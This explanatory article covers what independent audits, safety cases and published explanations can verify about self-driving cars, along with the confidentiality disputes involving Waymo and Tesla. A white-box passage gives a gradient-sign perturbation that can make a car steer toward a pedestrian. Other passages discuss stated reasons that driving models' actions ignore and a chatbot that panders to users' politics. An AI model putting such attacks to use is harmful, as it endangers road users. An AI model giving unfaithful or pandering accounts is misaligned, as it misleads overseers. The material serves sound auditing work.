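# Independent audits and published explanations of self-driving cars' decisions: what they can and cannot verify

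## What an outside check of a self-driving car can be asked to show

A self-driving car can drive without a human driver under at least some conditions. The hardware and software that drive it when engaged are called its automated driving system (ADS). The standards body SAE International maintains a scale of vehicle automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means that nobody on board has to watch the road or take over, but the system works only within limits set by the company. These limits, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the company intends the system to drive. For example, a robotaxi's ODD might include the streets of a single city in sun and rain but exclude snow.

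Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market, had opened its service in ten US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a survey in which only 13% of US drivers trusted riding in a self-driving car. Companies try to build trust by hiring outside auditors and publishing crash figures, and some newer driving models output a reason along with each manoeuvre. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that universities and research institutes have worked with developers for years on evaluating automated vehicles without agreeing on a preferred method. It therefore matters which claim a given check is meant to support.

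### From sensors to steering

An ADS starts from sensor data. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to get the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras to pick up signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar to track speed through rain, fog or dust. Other developers rely on cameras alone. The software turns this data into a planned path, typically a list of points (x, y), each marking where the car should be at a set moment in the next few seconds. A controller then converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The driving policy, or decision logic, is the part of the system that turns what the car perceives into a planned path and speed.

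Suppose a car is driving down a city street at 30 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the car brakes and stops short of her. How much of the decision to brake an auditor can inspect depends on how the company built the software and how much access it grants.

The older design is a chain of separate modules that detect objects, predict where they will move, and plan the car's path. This helps an auditor because there is a record of what each module passes to the next. The log might show that the detector registered a pedestrian 0.3 seconds after her leg came into view, that the prediction module placed her in the car's lane one second later, and that the planner then switched to a braking path. If the car had braked late, the log would show which step took too long. But the design has drawbacks as driving software. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision-Language-Action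 Models for Autonomous Driving* that hand-written rules and interfaces cope badly with unusual scenes, and that an error in perception grows as it passes down the chain. Waymo abandoned its many small modules because nobody could maintain them at scale.

End-to-end systems replace the chain with a single neural network that maps sensor data to a path or directly to control commands. Developers train it to imitate recorded driving, or by trial and error with rewards. They don't have to specify an intermediate step called "pedestrian", so the log of the van incident may hold little more than the input video and the braking path. An auditor can still experiment, for instance by erasing the pedestrian from the footage and rerunning the network to see whether it still brakes. But the auditor has no intermediate step to read, which is why Hu and colleagues describe such networks as largely "black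 boxes".

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images, and often a typed or spoken instruction and the car's own speed, and outputs a path along with sentences about the scene. Hu and colleagues write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input, F is a large vision-language model that condenses the input into an internal representation, and H is a smaller component, the action head, that turns the representation into an action a. Some systems use one model for all of this, while in others the language model works slowly in the background and passes guidance to a separate, faster planner, which can also enforce physical limits. Accepting instructions also creates a hazard. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that reverses on a user's command without adequately assessing what is around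 it.

On the street with the van, a VLA model might output "Slowing for a pedestrian emerging from behind the van". This text resembles a modular system's log, but it may not describe what caused the braking. In a modular system, the planner works from the detector's output, so the entry "pedestrian" is a cause of the braking. In some VLA designs, as the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains, the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. Even text generated before the path may not affect it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reserves the word "reasoning" for text that the model generates before it predicts the action, but still tests whether that text has any effect on the path.

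Deployed systems can mix these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model trained end to end. Its parts exchange learned numerical codes, but it also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that engineers can check. A language model provides information about rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead. A separate onboard layer tests each proposed path and can stop the car from following it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since a simpler approach would help newer rivals catch up.

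The mixture is easier to inspect than a bare network, but an auditor still faces two gaps. First, the list of detected objects may omit things that shaped the path, because the learned codes also carry information. Second, an observer on the pavement cannot tell whether the main model planned the stop behind the van or the checking layer rejected a path that would have carried on.

### The kinds of check

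In a process audit, an outside auditor checks whether a company has procedures that meet a named standard and whether it follows them. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification firm, has carried out two for Waymo. Waymo says the firm reviewed the policy documents behind its safety case, interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies, and spent several days on site watching the remote staff who answer cars' requests for help. The firm compared its findings with best-practice documents from AVSC, an industry consortium, and, for the safety case, with the international standard ISO 15026-2. As Waymo describes them, the audits did not assess how the cars drove.

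A behavioural test checks what the vehicle does in staged or simulated traffic, without looking inside the software. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from functional safety, the older discipline of checking whether hardware and software work as intended. A car whose components all work can correctly detect a vehicle cutting into its lane and still respond badly.

Certification is a formal declaration that a product or an organisation meets a named standard. The maker, a private firm or a state authority issues it, depending on the scheme, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone which one did.

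Companies also provide two kinds of evidence themselves, both on public pages. An outcome dashboard lists miles driven and crashes, and an explanation dashboard gives the company's account of why the car acted as it did in particular situations.

### Five claims

These checks can support at least five different claims about a self-driving car:

1. The company follows sound procedures.
2. The safety argument holds.
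3. The car behaves well in a given set of tests.
4. The car crashes less often than a benchmark.
5. A stated reason is the real reason for a decision.

Any one of them can be true while another is false.

An auditor who examines a company's procedures might find that it keeps a register of hazards, that "person hidden by a parked vehicle" is on it, and that engineers rerun the relevant tests after each software release. These findings are useful because a company without such habits will probably miss problems, but they do not establish that the car stops for the pedestrian. Waymo, whose safety case procedures passed TÜV SÜD's audit, has also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports. The recall does not prove the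 audit wrong, since good procedures should lead a company to notice faults and recall cars, but it does show that passing the audit was not a verdict on the driving.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose one argues that the car passes parked vehicles at no more than 30 km/h, responds within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it can stop in about 9 metres. That is within the 10 metres at which it can first see a person emerging. The arithmetic is right, but suppose all the braking measurements come from a dry track, while the ODD includes rain. If the car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs almost 13 metres to stop and would still be doing about 17 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. The argument can fail in this way even if every engineer followed the procedure,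 and a small team with poor paperwork could produce one that holds.

A sound argument also does not guarantee good results in every test. The company could make its case by keeping the cars off streets with parked vans. The argument would then hold for the stated use, but the same car might do badly on a track where a tester rolls a dummy out from behind a van.

If the car stops in each of twenty runs, that track test provides good evidence of how it behaves at the distances, speeds and lighting conditions tested. How far the result extends to a child on a scooter at dusk is a matter of judgement, unless the test also samples from realistic traffic. Liu and colleagues propose using both set scenarios that end in a pass or a fail and simulated traffic from which testers estimate how often the car would crash. They also note that a hard stop can cause a rear-end collision, so the definition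 of a pass needs care: a car that avoids the pedestrian but is hit from behind has not clearly behaved well. Twenty successful stops provide no evidence about the company's procedures. They also don't establish what in the scene triggered the braking, because a car that braked sharply beside every parked van would pass too.

Crash rates describe the fleet as a whole. The Congressional Research Service cites industry reviews of Level 4 cars that found 85% fewer crashes with injuries and 57% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers, over roughly 7 million miles. It adds that these cars operate only in limited areas, which makes comparison with general driving hard, and that a software update can make a car perform differently than it did when the record was compiled. The stop behind the van would not appear in these figures, because nothing was hit. A fleet can therefore have a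 low crash rate and still repeat a specific failure. Waymo reports more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but it has also faced scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Good test results do not establish a low crash rate either, because the tests may leave out the situations in which the car does crash.

Finally, an outside check can be asked to show how faithful a stated reason is, meaning how closely it reflects what actually produced the action. A car might make a perfect stop and display "Slowing for a pedestrian emerging from behind the van." Even if that correctly describes the street, the reason is unfaithful if the car would have taken the same path with any other text. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports two driving VLA models whose paths hardly changed when researchers gave them contradictory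 reasons.

A faithful explanation does not imply good driving. Suppose the car's software classes a pedestrian beside a van as a signpost, keeps its speed for that reason, and outputs "Continuing: the object beside the van is a signpost". The explanation is faithful even though the car is about to hit the pedestrian. That explanation would be useful to an investigator, but it is not evidence that the car drives safely.

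### What the law asks for before sale

Countries differ in who must confirm that a car meets safety standards before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet every applicable federal standard and may then sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, says the federal government does not engage in "type approval". The agency can test vehicles after they go on sale, investigate defects and oversee recalls. Its published test procedures govern its own compliance tests, as NHTSA (2020) restated, and manufacturers need not design their cars so that those procedures can be run on them.

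The existing standards cover things like brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, so a US maker's certificate provides almost no information about any of the five claims. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADSs only on 10 March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Claims Journal that officials aim to finish before the end of President Trump's term. NHTSA does review cars in advance if they don't meet the existing standards, for example because they have no manual controls. It has given Zoox, a robotaxi company, an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 such vehicles a year for two years, according to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

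In many other countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, in two identical sets, one under a 1958 treaty and one under a 1998 treaty. Under the 1958 treaty, cars produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition. The forum's officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027.

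These rules require makers to have audited safety governance, credible testing, evidence that the system poses "no unreasonable risk", continuous monitoring and a record of safety-relevant data. The list does not include stated reasons for the car's decisions. Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

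## Agreeing access and confidentiality

Most of the evidence about a self-driving car belongs to the company that built it. Before an auditor can check anything that isn't visible from the street, the auditor and the company have to agree on what the auditor may examine and how much of it the public may read. These can differ, as when a regulator holds a company's complete answers but the public file is blank.

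### Levels of access

An auditor needs little or no permission to ride in the car or watch it from the pavement. Doing so shows how the car behaved on certain streets on certain days, which is weak evidence that it would behave well in a planned set of tests and almost no evidence about its crash rate. Even a car that crashed once every 330 miles on average would complete a 1,000-mile trial without crashing about one time in twenty. A passenger may see "Slowing for a pedestrian emerging from behind the van" on a display, but cannot find out whether the car would have slowed without the pedestrian.

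A company can go further and let the auditor feed recorded or simulated sensor data to the driving software and see what path it returns. With this black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but nothing in between. The claim about behaviour in tests becomes much easier to check, because the auditor can rerun the scene with the parked van a thousand times and move the pedestrian a little each time. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and covers situations that have not come up yet. The paper adds that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. For a car, that holds only if the company supplies the version its cars actually run and any simulated sensor data are close enough to real data.

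Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor with only this access will miss a lot. There are too many possible inputs to test. If ten features of the van scene can vary, such as the pedestrian's height, her speed and the angle of the sun, and each has ten settings, the scene has ten billion versions. The auditor has to guess which ones matter, and good results on the versions tested cannot rule out a failure in the rest without further assumptions. The auditor also cannot study components separately, such as the main driving model and a layer that vetoes bad paths. A company that knows the test scenes can adjust the software to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

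Black-box access is even less useful for checking stated reasons. Casper and colleagues report that explanations built only from inputs and outputs often mislead because they fail to identify which parts of the input caused the output. An auditor may learn that the pedestrian affected the car's path by erasing her from the footage. To learn whether the model's sentence about her affected the path, the auditor has to replace that sentence inside the model and see whether the path changes. This requires some access to the model's intermediate steps, known as grey-box access.

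White-box access means full access to the model, including its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model outputs. With the weights, an auditor can search for failures instead of guessing at them. Let L be a quantity that rises as the planned path passes closer to the pedestrian. The auditor computes the gradient of L with respect to the input image x, which gives the effect on L of making each pixel slightly brighter or darker. Then the auditor shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the more dangerous direction:

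x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Repeating this step can produce images that look ordinary to a person but make the car drive towards the pedestrian. An auditor without the weights would have to estimate the same gradient from a large number of queries.

The model's internal codes can also help test a stated reason. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's internal codes which politics a user has declared, that is stronger evidence against pandering than many even-handed answers. Similarly, if no classifier can detect the pedestrian in the codes a driving model uses to plan its path, "slowing for a pedestrian" is unlikely to be the real reason the car braked. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect, and a failure to detect the pedestrian could mean that the classifier was poor.

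To check a safety argument, an auditor needs logs, test results, training data and engineering documents, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. In the earlier example of a car that stops in 9 metres, only the test records would reveal that all the braking measurements came from a dry track. To check the claim about crash rates, the auditor has to compare the published miles and crashes with the vehicles' logs. Training data can help the auditor choose what to test next. If the recordings include hardly any children on scooters at dusk, the auditor can test how the car responds to them. But if the company chooses which records to hand over, the auditor can vouch only for those records.

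Interviews are the best way to find out whether a company follows its own procedures. A policy may require engineers to rerun the pedestrian tests before each software release, and the people who ship the releases know whether that happens when a deadline is close. But they cannot tell an auditor how a neural network will respond to a scene nobody has tested.

### How far the auditor has to trust the company

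*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that depend largely on access. The paper is about developers of general-purpose AI models, but an auditor of a car company has the same problem, because most of the evidence comes from the company being audited.

For limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks querying the system and reading selected documents, and they largely accept the company's statements without checking them. They would probably miss a gap between what the documents prescribe and what staff do. Moderate assurance takes months. Auditors see some of the model's internals, read the unredacted safety case, interview staff in several departments and rerun a sample of the company's own tests. They also check that the model they were given is the one in use. These checks can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but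 the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

High assurance requires white-box access over several years and auditors paid by someone other than the audited company. Very high assurance is meant to catch deliberate deception by a company with ample resources. Brundage and colleagues consider high assurance very difficult at present and very high assurance infeasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that limited assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000, moderate assurance $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year.

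TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo are hard to place on this scale. The auditors conducted interviews and spent several days on site, as they would for moderate assurance, but did not assess how the cars drove. A reader who heard only that Waymo had passed an "independent audit" could easily assume the auditors had checked more than they did. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should publish their access and methods, because nobody can interpret the result without knowing them.

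The contract should therefore settle this before work starts. For a car company, it should also specify the software version under test and who picks the test scenes. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator for disputes over access, and a chance for the company to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. They say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without an adequate reason. An auditor who asks for wet-road braking data and gets neither the data nor a good explanation should say so in the report.

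### How filings stay out of public view

Regulators can demand material that a private auditor might never see, but US law gives companies ways to keep it from everyone else. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to request government records, but its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A carmaker that sends documents to NHTSA marks the sensitive pages "Confidential Business Information" and attaches a letter asking the agency to withhold them.

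The letters rely on a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Under that decision, commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The public benefit of disclosure is not part of this test.

Companies can claim confidentiality for an entire response. In June 2025, Tesla did so for its answers to NHTSA's questions, which included how its robotaxis would cope with poor weather. The agency told Reuters' Shepardson that federal law limits what it can make public once a company has marked it confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), an August memo, records that Tesla had answered a follow-up email from the agency and that its request for confidentiality covered the whole answer, which was enough to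 keep any version out of the public file.

California's Public Records Act presumes that records are open, and an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. But the act exempts privileged material, and the state's Evidence Code gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege to keep it from disclosure. The privilege does not apply if secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". A Californian who wants to see a safety filing could in principle invoke this exception, which has no equivalent in the *Argus Leader* test.

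### Waymo's suit against the California DMV

Waymo claimed the trade-secret privilege in 2022. In 2021 it had applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy its cars on public streets. Its application and its answers to follow-up questions covered how the cars carry out basic driving tasks and interact with support staff. That October, the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested these records. Waymo supplied redacted copies, the requester challenged the redactions, and Waymo agreed to release a little more. The DMV then said it would have to hand over everything unless a court ordered otherwise, so Waymo sued the DMV.

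In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the Sacramento County Superior Court judge had to weigh how likely Waymo was to win in the end against the harm either side would suffer in the meantime. She rated Waymo's chances as very high. Waymo had filed detailed declarations about its trade secrets, and the court had no evidence that withholding the material would conceal fraud or cause injustice. On 22 February 2022 she granted a preliminary injunction, which bars release of the material until the court can hear the case in full.

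Nobody had argued against the injunction, though. The DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose it, and the person who had requested the records never appeared. The exception for injustice is of little use if the only party with a reason to invoke it does not appear. O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022) points out that a court could still decide that the material did not qualify as a trade secret. Engadget's headline, *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*, makes the ruling sound more final than it was.

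The DMV had the unredacted application throughout and could use it in deciding on the permit, but outsiders had no access to it. The argument that a car is safe enough to deploy rests partly on what it does in an emergency and when remote staff are called on, so nobody can judge that argument properly with those details redacted.

### Redacted crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Each report includes a short narrative, which companies can ask the agency to redact. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla was for months the only operator of automated driving systems that redacted every narrative in full. In May 2026, it lifted the redactions on all 17 crash narratives.

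Electrek judged that most of the crashes were not the driving system's fault, though a few were worrying. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two happened while a remote employee was driving the car, with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers on board. Anyone calculating a crash rate from the reports has to decide whether to count such crashes. If these two are among the 17, excluding them would cut the driving system's count by about 12%. A critic could argue that they should stay in because remote driving is part of the service. While Tesla kept the narratives secret, nobody outside the company could debate this, and Tesla was hiding facts in its favour as well as embarrassing ones.

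Tesla's reports on its driver-assistance features are still mostly redacted. These features are Level 2 systems, not ADSs, because a human driver must supervise them at all times, but the reporting order covers them too. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches the redacted entries one by one with local news stories about fatal accidents. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cases in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons that Tesla redacted. The Dutch file on the system is also closed to the public, so prior approval by an authority does not by itself make the records public.

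A readable narrative is also only a summary, and the data behind it can stay confidential. Tesla has repeatedly asked for this. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), dated 16 December, covers data on 22 reported crashes, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), sent the following March, covers data on eight.

### The Cybercab filing

The Cybercab is a Tesla robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put it into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the inquiry examines "the process and technical data on which Tesla relied when certifying" the car. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) require a foot control for the brakes. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla,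 unlike Zoox, did not petition for an exemption.

A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, to be answered under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. The agency asked which standards Tesla considers inapplicable to a car with no driver. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects this to be the core of the company's defence. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls in order to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It replied, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version contained only one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

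NHTSA had asked Tesla about certification to vehicle standards, so this was not a refusal to explain how the car drives. A complete public answer might have explained how a car without a brake pedal can comply with a brake-pedal rule, but it would not have explained how the car decides to brake for a pedestrian. Tesla also gave NHTSA its answers under oath, and the agency can act on them.

The public lost the chance to judge Tesla's legal reasoning. An interpretation of a published regulation does not seem like a trade secret, although test data in the same file might be one. NHTSA has meanwhile proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles with no manual driving mode, so part of the dispute may become moot before the public can read Tesla's argument.

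### The case for secrecy

Companies' main argument for confidentiality is that rivals would copy them. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) of 21 November makes this argument about its answers to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of an inquiry into crash reports that arrived months late. Tesla argued that the answers would show competitors how its software works, what data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents, which they would otherwise have to spend time and money to learn. Waymo told the Sacramento court much the same about its permit application.

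This argument is strong for model weights, since a rival that obtained them would have the driving model itself, but it is weak for crash narratives. A competitor learns next to nothing about braking software from reading that a car hit a bollard at 5 mph, and the other ADS operators competed without redacting their narratives completely. Tesla also asked for confidentiality "in perpetuity", though a description of software it replaced years ago can't be worth much to a rival. And it warned that "nefarious actors" might use the information to smear its brand, which may well be costly but is a different harm from a rival copying its software.

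Security is another reason for secrecy, because someone who stole the weights could use the gradient method described above to design a sticker that makes a car misread a road sign. Secrecy gives only partial protection, however. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed language models using open models, then found that the attacks carried over. The risk is also a stronger argument against publishing the weights than against showing them to a vetted auditor. Employees already have access, and companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors, so staff may be a greater leak risk than auditors.

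Companies also say that publicity would make them less forthcoming. According to the Los Angeles Times (2022), Waymo predicted in its lawsuit "a chilling effect across the industry", with developers reluctant to invest in California if the state had a record of releasing their secrets. This is partly plausible, since an engineer might describe a near miss frankly to a regulator in confidence but say much less if the account were going to appear in a newspaper. But the argument is much weaker when the regulator can compel sworn answers under threat of a nine-figure penalty.

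Finally, the cars film people who never agreed to it, and crash files can identify owners. In its November letter, Tesla cites vehicle identification numbers as a further reason to keep the entire submission confidential. An agency could instead delete the numbers, blur the faces and release the rest, but the time and place of a trip can sometimes identify a passenger whose face isn't visible. In such cases, a reasonable compromise is to show investigators the footage and publish only a description of it.

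All these arguments are stronger for some items than for others, so marking a whole file confidential is a problem. It gives the regulator or court no separate reasons to weigh for the test data, the legal argument and the identification numbers.

### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

A supervised data room is a secure office or an isolated computer system in which auditors can read files and run tests without taking copies away. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies use similar "clean rooms" during mergers, so that a small team can study another firm's secrets without passing them to coworkers who would profit from them. Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors examine nuclear facilities in person.

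An audit can also be done remotely. The auditor develops tests on a mock model, and the company runs them on the real one and returns the results. The company has to avoid returning any internal quantities that would let the auditor reconstruct the weights. The auditor has to keep the company from watching the tests, because the company could then tune the software to pass them next time. The public has to trust that the auditor is competent and independent, that the files are complete and that the model tested is the one in the cars.

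A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs a program on data that outsiders, including the machine's operator, cannot read. Using one means the public relies less on the discretion of either party's staff and more on the chip's manufacturer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out such a system for evaluating AI models, though only on small models that were not in production.

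Another option is to give the full report to the regulator and publish a summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest a standard structure covering the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The public must trust the regulator to read the full report and act on it, and trust that the summary is fair. Requiring a minimum of content matters because a company free to write its own public version may publish only one sentence.

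Fingerprinting guards against a different problem, which is that a company might alter its records after a crash. A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string, the fingerprint. Any change to the file produces a different string, and there should be no practical way to find a second file with the same one. Suppose that on day n the company's cars produce the log Lₙ. The company picks a secret random number rₙ, so that nobody can work out the log's contents by testing guesses, and publishes

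hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ, Lₙ)

Each fingerprint includes the one before it, so the company cannot later add or remove a day without breaking the sequence. If a car hits a pedestrian and the case reaches court a year later, the company gives the court's expert Lₙ and rₙ. The expert recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If someone has changed the recorded time when the car detected the pedestrian, the two will not match.

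The public still has to trust that the log was accurate and complete when the car wrote it. A matching fingerprint doesn't help if the car never recorded the detection time. The company can also refuse to open the log, although it can no longer deny that the log exists. Brundage and colleagues include tamper-evident logging in very high assurance, which they consider out of reach for now, but they mean logging across a company's whole computing infrastructure, a far larger job than fingerprinting a daily file from each car.

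With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can convince others that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. It would start by publishing a commitment C to its model weights W, which hides the weights but prevents the company from swapping in others later. The auditor then announces a test scene x. The company runs the model and publishes the resulting path y, with a proof that it knows weights W that match C and produce y from x. Anyone can check the proof with a public program. A company that had made up the path would have a negligible chance of passing, and a reader learns nothing about the weights beyond what the path reveals. The company could also keep the individual paths secret and prove only that the car stopped in at least 990 of 1,000 scenes.

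Such a proof would strongly support a claim about behaviour in tests, and it could also support claims about stated reasons. The company might prove that the planned path changes when someone replaces the model's sentence with a contradictory one. But the public would have to trust that the cars on the road run the committed weights and that the simulated scenes resemble real streets. The proof also leaves out the brakes, the sensors and any separate checking layer, unless the company includes them in the statement it proves. Generating a proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method suits a selection of test scenes better than every decision on the road. Fingerprints and proofs also both depend on cryptography, and Brundage and colleagues list undiscovered cryptographic flaws among the risks that would remain even at very high assurance.

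For now, a data room combined with a full report to the regulator is the most practical way to examine a safety case or a model's internals. Fingerprints are easy enough to add straight away. These measures don't cover material the company keeps out of the arrangement, and the table lists what outsiders then cannot check.

| Withheld item | Claim that outsiders cannot check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
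| Release checklists, internal audits and records of exceptions | The company follows sound procedures | Evidence that staff do what the policies require |
| Full safety case, with its test data | The safety argument holds | The assumptions behind the conclusion, such as a dry road |
| Emergency protocols and rules for remote staff | The safety argument holds | What happens when the car cannot cope alone |
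| Test scenes, pass criteria and failed runs | The car behaves well in a given set of tests | How hard the tests were and how many runs the company left out |
| Software version tested | The car behaves well in a given set of tests | Whether the result applies to cars now on the road |
| Crash narratives | The car crashes less often than a benchmark | Which crashes belong in the count |
| Miles by road type and area | The car crashes less often than a benchmark | Whether human drivers in the comparison faced similar conditions |
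| Sensor recordings and logs of a particular manoeuvre | A stated reason is the real reason | What the car detected, and when |
| Model weights, or a way to run altered inputs and text through the model | A stated reason is the real reason | Whether the path would change if the reason did |
| Auditor's scope, access and methods | Whichever claim the audit is meant to support | How much the auditor took on trust |
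| Basis for certifying the car to federal vehicle standards | None of the five | Whether the maker had good grounds to certify the car |

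## Reviewing the safety case and the company's procedures

For an auditor with access to the company's files, the main document is the safety case. Judging whether its argument holds is different from judging whether the company has good procedures for writing and updating such arguments. The audits that self-driving companies have announced were mostly about procedures.

### Taking a safety case apart

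A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians within its ODD. Nobody can test that claim directly, so engineers split it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result or a driving log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the narrow claims to the broad one. Assumptions are what the engineers accept as true without evidence. Many companies draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows.

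For the street with the parked van, one small branch of the tree might look like this:

| Element | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van | The rows below |
| Argument | The car needs less distance to stop than it has when she comes into view | Stopping-distance calculation |
| Supporting claim | It passes parked vans at no more than 30 km/h | Speed settings in the planner |
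| Supporting claim | It starts braking within 0.5 seconds of her coming into view | 200 staged runs on a track |
| Supporting claim | It brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road | Brake tests |
| Supporting claim | She comes into view at least 10 metres ahead | Measured sight lines past parked vans |
| Assumption | The road is level | None |

The calculation uses d = vt + v²/2a, where v is the car's speed, t its response time and a its braking rate. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the car covers 4.2 metres before it brakes and 5.0 metres while braking, so it stops in about 9.1 metres. This argument fails in rain, as explained earlier. Suppose the company has fixed that by slowing the car to 22 km/h on wet roads, where it then stops in under 8 metres. This fix assumes that the car can detect when the road is wet.

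A defeater is a claim that, if true, would break a step in the argument. Reviewers list as many as they can think of and ask the company to show that each is false or harmless. For example, a 5% downhill slope would weaken the braking to about 6.5 metres per second squared and lengthen the stop to 9.5 metres. The car would still stop in time, so the reviewers can cross this defeater off their list, and the company can replace the assumption "the road is level" with a limit on gradient.

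Other defeaters undermine the evidence. The reviewer finds in the track records that 0.5 seconds was the average of the 200 runs, and that in some the car took 0.7 seconds. In those runs it would have hit the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. The branch holds only if the response time is at most 0.6 seconds, so the company has to cite its slowest runs or lower the speed. The speed claim has just as little margin, since the stopping distance at 32 km/h is already 10.1 metres. A setting in the planner is poor evidence of how fast the cars go, so the reviewer should ask for logged speeds.

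A defeater can also expose a gap in the reasoning even when every measurement is correct. The table shows that the car can stop in time once it responds, but not that it responds every time. Even if it responded in all 200 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that met ten such pedestrians a day would fail to respond about once a week. A log showing that a car hit somebody in this situation on the street would defeat the claim itself, however well organized the argument is, so it makes sense to ask for incident records before reading it.

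Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute turned this practice into a method called eliminative argumentation, which expresses confidence as the number of defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) that have been removed. A count of five out of eight is useful because it shows that three remain. But a reviewer who thinks of only two defeaters and removes both gets a perfect score, so reviewers should check the list of defeaters as carefully as the reasons for removing them.

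### What the standards ask for

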